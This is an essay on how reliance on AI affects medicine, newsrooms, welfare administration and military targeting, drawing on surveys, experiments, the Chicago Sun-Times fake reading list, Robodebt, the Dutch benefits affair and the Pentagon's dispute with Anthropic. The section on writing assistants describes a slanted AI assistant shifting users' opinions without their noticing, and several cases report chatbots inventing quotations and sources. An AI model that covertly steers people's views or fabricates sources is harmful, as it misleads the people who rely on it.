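In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that autonomous AI may soon give better care than doctors who use AI, at least for some tasks. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people improved on AI's results when they were better than it at the task and made them worse when they were not. They also point to deskilling, the loss of skill that can come from relying on AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that two of the four have business interests in medical AI. Most of the *JAMA* essay's evidence comes from simulated patients, as its authors admit.

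There may be little point in keeping doctors in practice at some tasks that AI can do. One autonomous system examined photographs of the eyes of 900 people with diabetes, and correctly identified 87.2% of those with eye disease and 90.7% of those without it. No specialist had to look at the photographs during the visit. If the system broke down, most patients could come back the following week. There is little reason for every family doctor to learn to read these photographs.

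The argument is weaker for planning a patient's treatment. The doctors in Wu and colleagues' study thought of useful things the AI had left out, so patients could lose something if those doctors stopped practising. That advantage may not last, because the models are improving quickly. The 106 experiments also tested people and AI working together under conditions that were not necessarily the best possible. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study gained much more from GPT-4 than those in Goh and colleagues' study did, on the same kind of cases.

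Even if an AI were much better, people would still need a way to tell that it was. In breast screening, researchers can do this by counting the cancers that appear later. For treatment plans, Wu and colleagues had to ask 29 doctors, most of them specialists, to rate thousands of possible actions. If specialists lost the ability to judge a plan without AI, researchers would find it much harder to test the next model or notice that the current one had got worse. This is a reason for some specialists, though perhaps not every doctor, to keep practising without AI.

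Colonoscopy is a harder case. A laboratory can confirm that a growth the doctor removed was an adenoma, but it never receives the adenomas that both the doctor and the AI missed, and those may take years to show up as cancer. Even with AI, the doctor also has to steer the camera and remove the growths by hand. For now, hospitals have good reason to make sure these doctors can still find adenomas without AI, especially since it seems to help experienced doctors little in everyday practice.

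## What do newsrooms risk when journalists rely on AI?

A hospital can have a laboratory test whether a growth was an adenoma, but a newspaper has no equivalent test for its stories. An invented quotation looks the same in print as a real one, so someone has to check each quotation before publication, usually by ringing the person quoted or finding the original document. Journalists call this verification, and it is much of what separates a news report from a rumour.

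A newsroom also has to be independent, which means deciding for itself what to cover and how. If a local paper checks every figure in police press releases but never looks into anything else the police do, its crime reports could be accurate, but the police would still be choosing its stories. AI can harm verification or independence without harming the other. A chatbot that makes up a quotation harms verification, while a tool that suggests the same few topics to every reporter harms independence, even if all its facts are right.

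### Who decides, task by task

In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) reviewed 209 sources on AI and journalism. They divide editorial authority into the right to decide what gets published, the standing to say what is true, and responsibility for the result. They argue that AI separates these. The journalist still answers for the article, but more of the judgement in it comes from the model. Newsrooms let this happen without deciding to, because the model's text sounds like the newspaper's own, the deadline is close, and fixing a draft can take more effort than writing one.

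Their catalogue of AI uses rarely specifies who makes the final decision in each task. The table gives some idea by showing what a journalist would have to do to disagree with the tool in five tasks. The percentages come from *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, 2025), which surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 British journalists.

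| Task | Journalists using AI for it at least monthly | What moves to the tool | What stays with the journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding stories | 22% (story research) | Which leads she sees | Which of those she pursues |
| Transcribing | 49% | Very little, if she keeps the recording | Which quotations to use |
| Drafting | 10% (first drafts) | The angle, the order and what to leave out | Approval, and the blame for mistakes |
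| Editing | 30% (grammar and copy-editing) | Some wording and emphasis | The final text |
| Distributing | No comparable figure | Which readers see which story | Which stories are on offer |

Transcribing is the safest of the five. AI transcribes some languages and dialects poorly, but a reporter who doubts a line can replay the recording. Using AI to find stories is riskier, because she can ignore a lead she doesn't like but won't know about one the tool never showed her.

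Using AI to write drafts shifts more authority from the reporter to the software, because a draft already has an angle. The reporter can change the angle, but first she has to think of a different one. Sorrentino and colleagues cite research in which experts, including journalists, had fewer new insights when they started from an algorithm's suggestions. In distribution, editors used to choose one front page for everybody. Where software picks stories for each reader, editors choose only which stories it can pick from.

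The review doesn't show how often authority has moved, because it interprets other people's research, much of it chosen for dealing with authority. Newspapers also printed press releases and agency stories almost unchanged long before AI.

### What journalists do with AI

Thurman and colleagues asked British journalists how often they worked with AI, and 36% said never. But when they then asked about 31 tasks one by one, only 16% said they never used AI for any of them, and 56% reported using it at least weekly. American federal judges were similarly inconsistent about their own use. A newsroom that wants to know how its staff use AI should therefore also ask about particular tasks.

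Thurman and colleagues suggest that some journalists don't feel comfortable telling co-workers that they use AI. Story research came fourth among the tasks for which journalists used AI themselves, but eighth among those for which they saw their outlet using it. Hiding AI use would be a problem for verification, since an editor who doesn't know that a chatbot suggested a source has less reason to check that the source exists.

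The survey also found little evidence that AI frees journalists for more complex and creative work. Frequent users were no more satisfied than others with the time they had for such work, and were more likely to say they did too much low-level work. But journalists with a lot of low-level work may have more reason to use AI.

These answers date from August to November 2024, and use has probably grown since. *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by Cision, which sells services to publicists. Only a fifth said they didn't use AI, down from a third a year earlier. Training seems to lag behind. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026) reports on a survey of 448 people in newsrooms across 86 countries, in which 61% of newsrooms offered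 no formal training in new skills. The article was published in partnership with one of the survey's organisers.

Cifliku and Heuer interviewed 21 journalists at local and regional papers in western Germany between June and August 2025 for *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026). The journalists had an average of 19 years' experience. The researchers asked how they used AI, then how they would investigate local crime using hundreds of police press releases, first without AI and then with it. Finally, the researchers showed them videos of two prototypes that collected the releases, put the details into a spreadsheet and drew maps.

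The journalists mostly used AI for text, such as headlines, summaries and brainstorming, and hardly ever for data. One said colleagues praised him for headlines ChatGPT had written. Most didn't trust AI's answers, and several said checking them could take more time than the tool saved. But another journalist saw no need for the AI to explain its steps, and would trust it as he trusts his laptop, without knowing how it works.

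Several journalists said they would avoid the crime investigation because they lacked the skills. Many preferred to wait for the police's annual statistics, though one pointed out that police officers make mistakes too, and that his name is on the article. An AI tool that let him count the incidents himself would make him less dependent on the police's conclusions, though he would still be counting only what the police had chosen to publish. A local paper that used such a tool could also become more dependent on a software company.

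### The summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times*

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* came with a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". It recommended 15 books, but 10 of the titles and descriptions were false. For example, it credited the novelist Min Jin Lee with *Nightshade Market*, a "riveting tale set in Seoul's underground economy", which she never wrote.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to research the list and hadn't checked the results. He said he normally tries to vet such material but "missed this content entirely", PEN America reports. He had written the guide for King Features, a company owned by the publisher Hearst that sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers. King Features said it strictly forbids writers to create material with AI and that Buscaglia hadn't told it he was using AI. It was unclear who at King Features was supposed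 to edit his work, according to Bauder (2025), in *Fictional fiction*.

The *Sun-Times* circulation department had bought the guide to save money, without involving the paper's journalists. A vice president of Chicago Public Media, which owns the paper, admitted that nobody there had reviewed it. He told 404 Media for *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the company had never reviewed supplements from King Features, because it assumed that a newspaper publisher would have edited them. Readers could not have known this, since the cover carried the paper's name and did not show that the guide came from outside, as Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) points out. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had published the same guide three days earlier, also without involving its newsroom.

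A book blogger noticed the fake titles on Monday evening and posted a photograph of the list. By Tuesday morning hundreds of people were commenting on it. When a colleague alerted Melissa Bell, the head of Chicago Public Media, she thought the photograph was itself an AI-generated joke, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*.

Checks by Buscaglia, King Features or the paper could have stopped the list. Buscaglia skipped his, nobody outside King Features knows whether an editor there read the copy, and the paper had no check in place. Deskilling wasn't the cause, because an editor could have found the problem within minutes by searching for almost any of the ten titles. Automation bias wasn't the cause at the paper either, because nobody there knew that AI was involved. The staff trusted a supplier and would have printed a human writer's inventions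 just as readily. Bell made much the same point in her apology, quoted in Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*: "people made choices to allow this to happen."

The company now requires editors to review outside material, which must be labelled with its source and must not look like the newsroom's own work. This seems better than relying on a ban. King Features already had a ban, and it failed, just as the law school's ban failed to stop the New Jersey judge's intern.

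Invented quotations are harder to catch than a book that doesn't exist, because an editor may have to find the speaker to check them. *The Atlantic* found invented quotations and experts elsewhere in the guide, eWeek reports. The Columbia Journalism Review describes how Vandermeersch, a senior journalist with the publisher Mediahuis, put AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations into 15 of 53 newsletter posts. He had worked from AI summaries of reports, trusting that they were accurate. He blamed himself for making this mistake "with all my years of experience and knowledge". Another reporter uncovered the problem by searching for the quotations elsewhere and not finding them.

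Adding editors doesn't help much if they don't look at the original reporting. *An AI company set out to fix news deserts* (Werdmuller) describes a company that used AI to produce news for places that had lost their local papers. The company's output included local reporters' work without credit, and its eleven human editors apparently never noticed.

### Depending on companies that the newsroom also covers

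Most newsrooms can't build their own AI. In the British survey, 57% of journalists said their main outlet used only tools from outside companies, 34% said it used both outside and in-house tools, and 9% said only in-house tools. Publicly owned outlets and those in large groups were more likely to have their own tools.

Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news, has argued since at least 2024 that AI deepens news organisations' dependence on technology companies. According to Sorrentino and colleagues' summary of this research, publishers already relied on these companies to reach readers and earn money, and now also rely on them to produce the news. Each use of the AI tools can also give the companies data that improves their models, which helps them compete with the publishers.

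Chatbots already compete with newsrooms for readers. The share of people who use chatbots for news each week has risen from 7% to 10%, but only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Journalists in the German interviews worried that people who can read a summary on Google will stop paying for a newspaper.

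Suppose a regional paper uses one company's AI to search court records and gets a fifth of its online readers through the same company's chatbot. If the paper then learns that the company's new data centre is draining a local reservoir, the editor might hesitate to publish the story even without a threat, because she knows the company could raise the price of the tool or show the paper's stories less often. Newspapers have long had the same problem with advertisers, but a paper with 200 advertisers can afford to lose one, while only a few companies make the leading AI models. Governments depend on some of the same suppliers, but they can pass laws.

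This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that any paper has softened its coverage. Publishers also have some power, since chatbots need reliable news to summarise. One of the German journalists suggested that papers supply it in return for payment. Readers may help too, because they still don't want AI to make their news, as *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports. But newsrooms have been slow to prepare. *A landmark study of AI in newsrooms* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a report on 160 newsroom AI projects, which found that newsrooms worried most about AI's threat to their business but had built the least to deal with it. Small papers are the least able to pay for such projects or to negotiate with AI companies.

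### Could a writing assistant change a journalist's mind?

A company could also influence the news by changing journalists' own opinions. In the 2023 experiment on social media described earlier, people who wrote with a slanted AI assistant tended to adopt its view, and most didn't notice the slant. A political reporter who used such an assistant every day for a year might end up with opinions that its supplier had chosen. But the experiment doesn't show whether such a shift lasts, and it didn't test journalists, who are used to writing about views they don't share.

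A slanted AI assistant could distort the news without changing any journalist's mind. If it leads 500 reporters to call a tax a "burden", the word will appear in 500 articles, whatever the reporters think of the tax. An editor reading one of those articles would probably see nothing wrong. She would have to compare many articles written with the assistant to many written without it to notice the slant.

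### Bylines, union contracts and newsroom rules

In spring 2026, journalists at McClatchy, a chain of 30 American newspapers including the *Miami Herald* and the *Sacramento Bee*, began withholding their names from some articles. McClatchy had introduced an AI tool that summarises reporters' articles and rewrites them for different audiences. Articles without a name carry a generic credit and are labelled as AI-assisted, according to Slashdot's *Newspaper Chain's Reporters Withhold Their Bylines to Protest 'AI-Assisted' Articles* (2026).

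At a meeting in March, a McClatchy manager said that reporters without a right to withdraw their bylines had to leave them on the AI versions of their work. If other reporters withdrew theirs, the company would still use the work. "It belongs to us," she said, according to Tedium (2026). Unions have limited how the company uses bylines, but some of its papers have no union.

McClatchy has a point, because editors have always shortened and rewritten reporters' work. But a reporter who has to put her name on a rewritten version takes responsibility for decisions she didn't make. The right to withdraw her byline protects her from that, but it doesn't let her stop the article, nor does it ensure that anyone checks the new version against her notes. A union that cared most about accuracy could ask for reporters to have the right to review each version before publication, though that would take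 some of the time the tool saves.

Newsrooms' rules on AI vary a good deal. In the British survey, 60% of journalists said their outlet had guidelines on at least one AI issue, 44% said it had rules on human oversight, and 27% said it had rules on bias. The Australian news site *Crikey* bans AI altogether. After a professor of AI complained that AI had written much of one contributor's article, *Crikey* removed that article and three others by her. The contributor said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and improve some phrases, but not to write. According to Press Gazette, *Crikey* hadn't sent her its guidelines beforehand.

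A ban this broad treats a spelling check much like an invented quotation, and it may encourage people to hide how they use AI. A more useful rule would probably require a journalist to be able to trace every fact and quotation to a source she has seen or heard herself, however she wrote the text. Buscaglia and Vandermeersch would have broken that rule. The *Crikey* contributor might not have, if her account is right. An editor could also check compliance by asking where a few facts in each article came from, whereas nobody can reliably tell from a finished article how much of it a chatbot wrote.

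### Stories that small newsrooms couldn't otherwise afford

Suppose a newspaper with three reporters covers a county where public bodies hold 20 meetings a week. The reporters can attend perhaps four. If AI transcribed and summarised the other 16, they might learn that a school board had quietly voted to close a school, and could then ring the board and the parents. The Associated Press has worked on a tool of this kind. Even if the AI missed a third of the important decisions, the reporters would learn of more of them than they do now. That benefit is hard to reconcile with the view of the legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey that AI by its nature undermines institutions such as the press.

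Some of the German journalists hoped for just this after watching the videos. They said such tools could make possible stories they had never had the time or money to do. But they were reacting to a scripted demonstration and hadn't used the prototypes, so Cifliku and Heuer could record only their hopes, not what they would have published.

The argument is strongest when AI finds leads and a reporter then verifies them, because a wrong summary wastes only a phone call. It is much weaker when the paper publishes the summaries themselves. In a county with no other reporters, only people who attended the meeting could notice that a summary got the vote wrong. The owner may also decide that 16 summarised meetings are enough coverage and cut one of the three reporters, which would leave fewer people to verify the leads.

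## What do governments risk when officials rely on AI?

A citizen who stops trusting the benefits office still has to deal with it, because no other office can pay her benefit, whereas a newspaper reader can cancel her subscription. The state can also force her to repay money it decides she owes, by cutting her payments or keeping her tax refund. And because one office serves everybody, a single wrong rule can affect hundreds of thousands of people before anyone corrects it.

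Officials who decide claims, advise ministers or identify military targets can all rely on AI too much, but some of their mistakes are harder to catch than others. A wrong benefits decision hurts a particular claimant, who may notice and complain. Bad advice to a minister may never be discovered. A soldier who misidentifies an aircraft may have only seconds to catch the mistake.

### Robodebt in Australia

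Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had only their annual earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system averaged the annual figure over the year's fortnights and compared that average with what each person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked them to prove that their report was right. If they couldn't, it demanded money back.

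Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then spends six months on benefits and truthfully reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. The system divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns her A$500 of earnings for every fortnight of the year. She therefore appears to have hidden A$6,500 (13 × A$500).

Robodebt used fixed rules, not modern AI. The government had hoped to use AI and consulted Data61, a national data science agency, which warned that the data might not be good enough, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) point out in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the scheme's harms were predictable because its rules were so simple. We can therefore learn little from Robodebt about how officials respond to a chatbot, but it does show what can happen when a government takes officials out of a decision.

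The department had compared benefit records with tax records for years, but a mismatch used to be only the start of an inquiry. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen for the strongest signs of overpayment, according to the overview by Australia's Royal Commission into the scheme (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2023). An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked her employer for exact figures. If he found that the student had earned everything before she claimed, he could close the case. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that by Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. That was about 52 times the rate at which officers used to review cases.

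Recipients had to do the checking themselves. A witness quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* objected that people don't keep pay records from years ago, and that the department could simply have asked their employers. According to ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, 526,000 people received debt notices. The scheme ended up costing the government about A$565 million, as Murray and colleagues note, although ministers had expected it to save billions.

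Some officials knew from the start that averaging might not comply with the law, as lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official intentionally misled the department in 2015, while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people, including a former minister, of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the scheme was lawful, and the scheme continued until the government's chief legal adviser found otherwise in September 2019. More caseworkers would have prevented many wrong debts, but they couldn't have made their superiors act on legal advice.

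### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as if they had cheated on childcare benefits. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

One part of the system was modern AI, a model that learned from past cases. From 2013 the authority used it to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International later reported that nobody told them why those applications had scored highly. They therefore reviewed each file without knowing what was supposedly wrong with it.

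Fraud officers picked many other families without the model. In one investigation in 2014, they stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. A legal rule determined the size of the debts. If a parent couldn't prove she had paid her own share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €12,000 and couldn't account for €300 might owe all €12,000. Officials believed the law left them no choice, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, when it ruled that they could ask for less.

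| Step | Australia before Robodebt | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Data-matching, limited to the strongest signs of overpayment | Data-matching on a far larger scale | Fraud officers and, from 2013, a learning model |
| Finding the facts | An officer asked the recipient and her employer | The recipient had to find old pay records | Parents had to produce receipts and contracts |
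| Setting the amount | An officer used actual earnings | A formula used average earnings | Officials applied an all-or-nothing rule |
| Modern AI? | No | No | Only in choosing some of the cases |

Requiring an official to review each case would have helped the Australian student more than the Dutch mother. In Australia, software had replaced officials' discretion. An official had already seen the Dutch mother's file, but a strict reading of the law had removed most of the discretion that Dutch officials had.

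Software can also prevent officials from using a new discretion that lawmakers have given them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examines a later Australian system that cancelled people's welfare payments. The law had changed to give officials discretion over these cancellations, but the system had not been updated to match.

In *Robodebt*, Moynihan warns against concluding that all automation is bad. Some American states automatically renew people's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so they don't lose cover over a missed form. If software renews someone's insurance by mistake, the state loses money, but if it issues a false debt, the person has to prove they don't owe it. A government could therefore let software approve claims but send every refusal or debt to an official. It would sometimes overpay, and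 officials would need enough time to check the software's findings rather than just confirm them.

### Do officials follow algorithms?

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on how people use algorithmic advice. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no sign of automation bias.

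The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype "selective adherence". Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no clear difference.

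This problem differs from automation bias, and a human reviewer could make it worse. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags 100 families from a minority and 100 from the majority. If officials clear half of the majority families but only a quarter of the minority ones, 75 minority families and 50 majority families remain under suspicion. The bias in this case came from the officials who were supposed to correct the algorithm's mistakes, since the algorithm treated both groups equally.

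The third experiment gave a similar task to 1,345 Dutch civil servants and again found no automation bias, but no selective adherence either. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had happened shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That would be encouraging if the effect lasted. But the civil servants may also have known what a researcher would be looking for, and they were not under the pressure of a real caseload.

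Decisions at an American child welfare agency give some support to human review. Call workers there saw a risk score when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The workers appropriately overrode the tool in most of these cases, and they often noticed when a score was too low. Racial disparities were smaller than if the agency had followed the algorithm alone, though no smaller than before it had the tool. These workers had other information about each family, such as what the caller had said, whereas the Dutch official knew only that a model had flagged a file.

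### Advice to ministers

Policy advisers seldom find out whether their advice was right, which is one reason Šucha thinks AI can do serious damage in ministries before anyone notices.

Šucha argues that a ministry consists largely of judgement that its people have built up over decades. They know which argument will persuade a particular minister, which precedent fits an unusual case, and which budget line hides a problem. They have written little of this down, and new staff learn it by working alongside them. AI lets a ministry produce the same number of briefs with fewer people. Managers then cut junior posts first, because AI can most easily match what juniors produce, but those are the posts in which people learn the work. Šucha warns that a ministry can lose its accumulated judgement in a single budget cycle.

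Suppose a ministry hires 30 graduates a year, and ten of each intake are still there after a decade. If it cancels one intake to save money, it will have ten fewer experienced officials a decade later. It can hire outsiders, but they won't know why the ministry previously rejected an idea. The manager who cancelled the intake will have met her savings target, but no one will have had a target for keeping that knowledge. Šucha proposes that ministries regularly test what their staff can do without AI, which would at least make the loss visible.

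The argument is plausible, but it depends on the stored judgement being good and on ministers using it. In the Robodebt case, government lawyers had identified the central legal problem before the scheme began, but Cabinet approved a proposal that didn't mention it. An adviser with long experience may also have learned mainly to tell ministers what they want to hear. A junior official with an AI tool could sometimes do better, for example by finding old legal advice that her seniors would rather not raise.

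Governments also buy advice from consultants, who may use AI without saying so. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the Targeted Compliance Framework, the welfare system that the Ombudsman was investigating. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and the firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

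The department said that the report's main findings and recommendations still stood. That may well be true, since the consultants could have based them on their own examination of the system. But the department had accepted and published the report without noticing the errors, just as the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a supplement that nobody there had read. An official who knew the Robodebt judgment well might have recognised that the quotation was false. A ministry that replaces such officials with consultants still needs their knowledge to check the consultants' work.

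### What trials in civil services have measured

The best-known trial gave Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, to 20,000 British civil servants in late 2024. They estimated that it saved them about 26 minutes a day each, or nearly two weeks a year. If real, this is a substantial gain and could mean quicker answers for citizens, but people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without help.

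Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation of Copilot at about the same time and compared users with non-users on a few set tasks. Users summarised reports and wrote emails a little faster and better, but analysed data in spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. Most users were satisfied with the tool, but the department found no robust evidence that the time they saved had made it more productive. The comparison involved few people, and its results for particular tasks may already be out of date because newer assistants are better with spreadsheets.

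Both trials lasted about three months, which is too short to show whether staff lose skills or whether managers cut posts. The 26 minutes saved are about 6% of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. This saving was spread in small amounts across thousands of jobs, so it didn't free whole posts that a department could cut. A finance minister could still take it to mean that the 20,000 civil servants could do the same work with nearly 1,200 fewer people.

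Pakistan's JudgeGPT trial is unusual in public administration because it linked an AI tool to official counts of completed work, though only by district. A tax office could go further by giving an AI assistant to randomly chosen teams. It could then count how many of each team's decisions are upheld on appeal, and have experts recheck a sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

### Automation bias in military decisions

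Armed forces have made fatal mistakes both by trusting automated systems and by ignoring them. In 2003, errors in the automatic identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Crews had become used to relying on the automated settings, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

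Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such advice in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

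People who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20% of its recommendations, compared with 25% for people who knew a moderate amount and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, but that they come to understand its limits as they learn more. People who had done well in the practice rounds also changed their answers less often.

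But a person who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, so the curve shows how readily people deferred to the AI, which is not quite the same as automation bias. The participants were also members of the public.

Kahn and colleagues addressed both problems by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and comparing them with 702 young people from the earlier experiment who had been to university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and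 untested advisers.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, so this is some evidence that training helps. But training may not be the cause, because the academy also selects its students and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets were no better than the civilians at taking up correct advice. In both groups, participants didn't switch in response to a correct recommendation in about 45% of all rounds with AI advice, though some may have trusted their first answer. A course that made soldiers more suspicious of AI might have prevented the Patriot accidents without saving the passengers on the Iranian airliner.

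Real operations can also make it hard for a soldier to disagree. The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources to help identify targets. One unit of 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. If the system failed, those 20 people couldn't do the work of 2,000, however good their judgement was. Kahn and colleagues point out that if orders required them to trust the system more than its accuracy justified, the fault would lie with senior officers rather than with anyone's automation bias.

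### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A military that relies this heavily on software also has to consider who controls that software. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, let the Pentagon use Claude, but not for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to require that AI contracts permit any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

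On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its removal as soon as practical and within 180 days. The long deadline suggests that parts of the department had come to depend on Claude to some extent.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that using Claude in the systems of the department or its contractors was a national security risk. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

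The government has a serious case for not depending on a supplier that can restrict how its AI is used. A commander who is planning a rescue can't wait for a company's approval, and a supplier that disagrees with a war might restrict its model partway through it. Voters can also remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no say in Anthropic's contracts. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, takes the court's ruling to mean that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

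Anthropic replies that the Pentagon punished it for declining a contract term. In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says he did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. If the ruling stands, other companies may hesitate to refuse any Pentagon request, according to the petition described in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

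A federal court in California had already ruled the other way in August on a parallel designation under a different law. The court found that designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The two courts reviewed separate decisions, so both rulings could stand, although Anthropic argues that they conflict. The appeals ruling was still in force in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the appeals court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

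If the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, it would no longer be bound by Anthropic's restrictions, but it would still depend on a supplier. A new supplier that accepted every lawful use could raise its prices, go bankrupt or release an update that makes its model worse at identifying aircraft. The Pentagon could reduce these risks by keeping a second supplier's model ready and by running fixed versions on its own computers, so that no company could change them without the Pentagon's knowledge. It would also need its own staff to test the models.

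Citizens have an interest in who sets the limits. An American who fears mass surveillance may be glad that a supplier refuses to help with it, but the supplier could agree to help in its next contract. If Congress wrote the same limit into law, the limit would apply whichever model the Pentagon used, and voters could hold members of Congress responsible for changing it.

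## Does AI undermine institutions by its nature, or only when it is used badly?

Legal limits on surveillance and steady hiring of graduates are remedies for AI that people buy, manage or regulate badly. Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, think that AI harms institutions even when people use it as intended. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, higher education and a free press. They revised the paper in June 2026 for publication in a law journal, and the new abstract keeps that phrase.

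### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps.

1. Institutions live by expertise that people build up and pass on, by decisions that people can stop and question, and by relationships between the people who work in them.
2. AI, as companies now design it, erodes all three.
3. People will not resist its shortcuts for long, and the pressure to save time and money will weaken any rules meant to restrain them.
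4. So the more an institution uses AI, the weaker it gets, until it fails.

Hartzog and Silbey use "expertise" to include how people work together as well as what each person knows. A hospital treats patients well because its staff defer to one another, delegate and evaluate each other's work. If a junior doctor asks a chatbot her questions instead of her senior, the senior has fewer chances to correct her.

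They argue that automation makes decisions worse by removing the moments when somebody could object. Institutions need those moments in order to change. The March of Dimes, an American charity, set out to cure polio, and after the vaccine succeeded it turned to preventing birth defects and premature births. Software that wrote better polio appeals would not have helped it make that choice, because somebody had to say that the old purpose was finished.

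Using AI can damage relationships between colleagues. When a young reporter asks a chatbot instead of her editor whether a source sounds reliable, she saves the editor five minutes, but each learns a little less about how the other thinks. Hartzog and Silbey fear that people who work this way lose their shared purpose and get out of practice at arguing in good faith.

It is less clear whether they blame AI's nature or its present form. In their draft, they say that AI weakens institutions by its nature, but they also blame "current design". They end by warning of social dissolution if no rules check AI's spread, which implies that rules could help. The AI researcher Gary Marcus admires the paper but, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, wanted "generative" added to its title, because he thinks its case holds against current approaches and not against every AI one could imagine, though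 the paper also covers facial recognition and automated content moderation.

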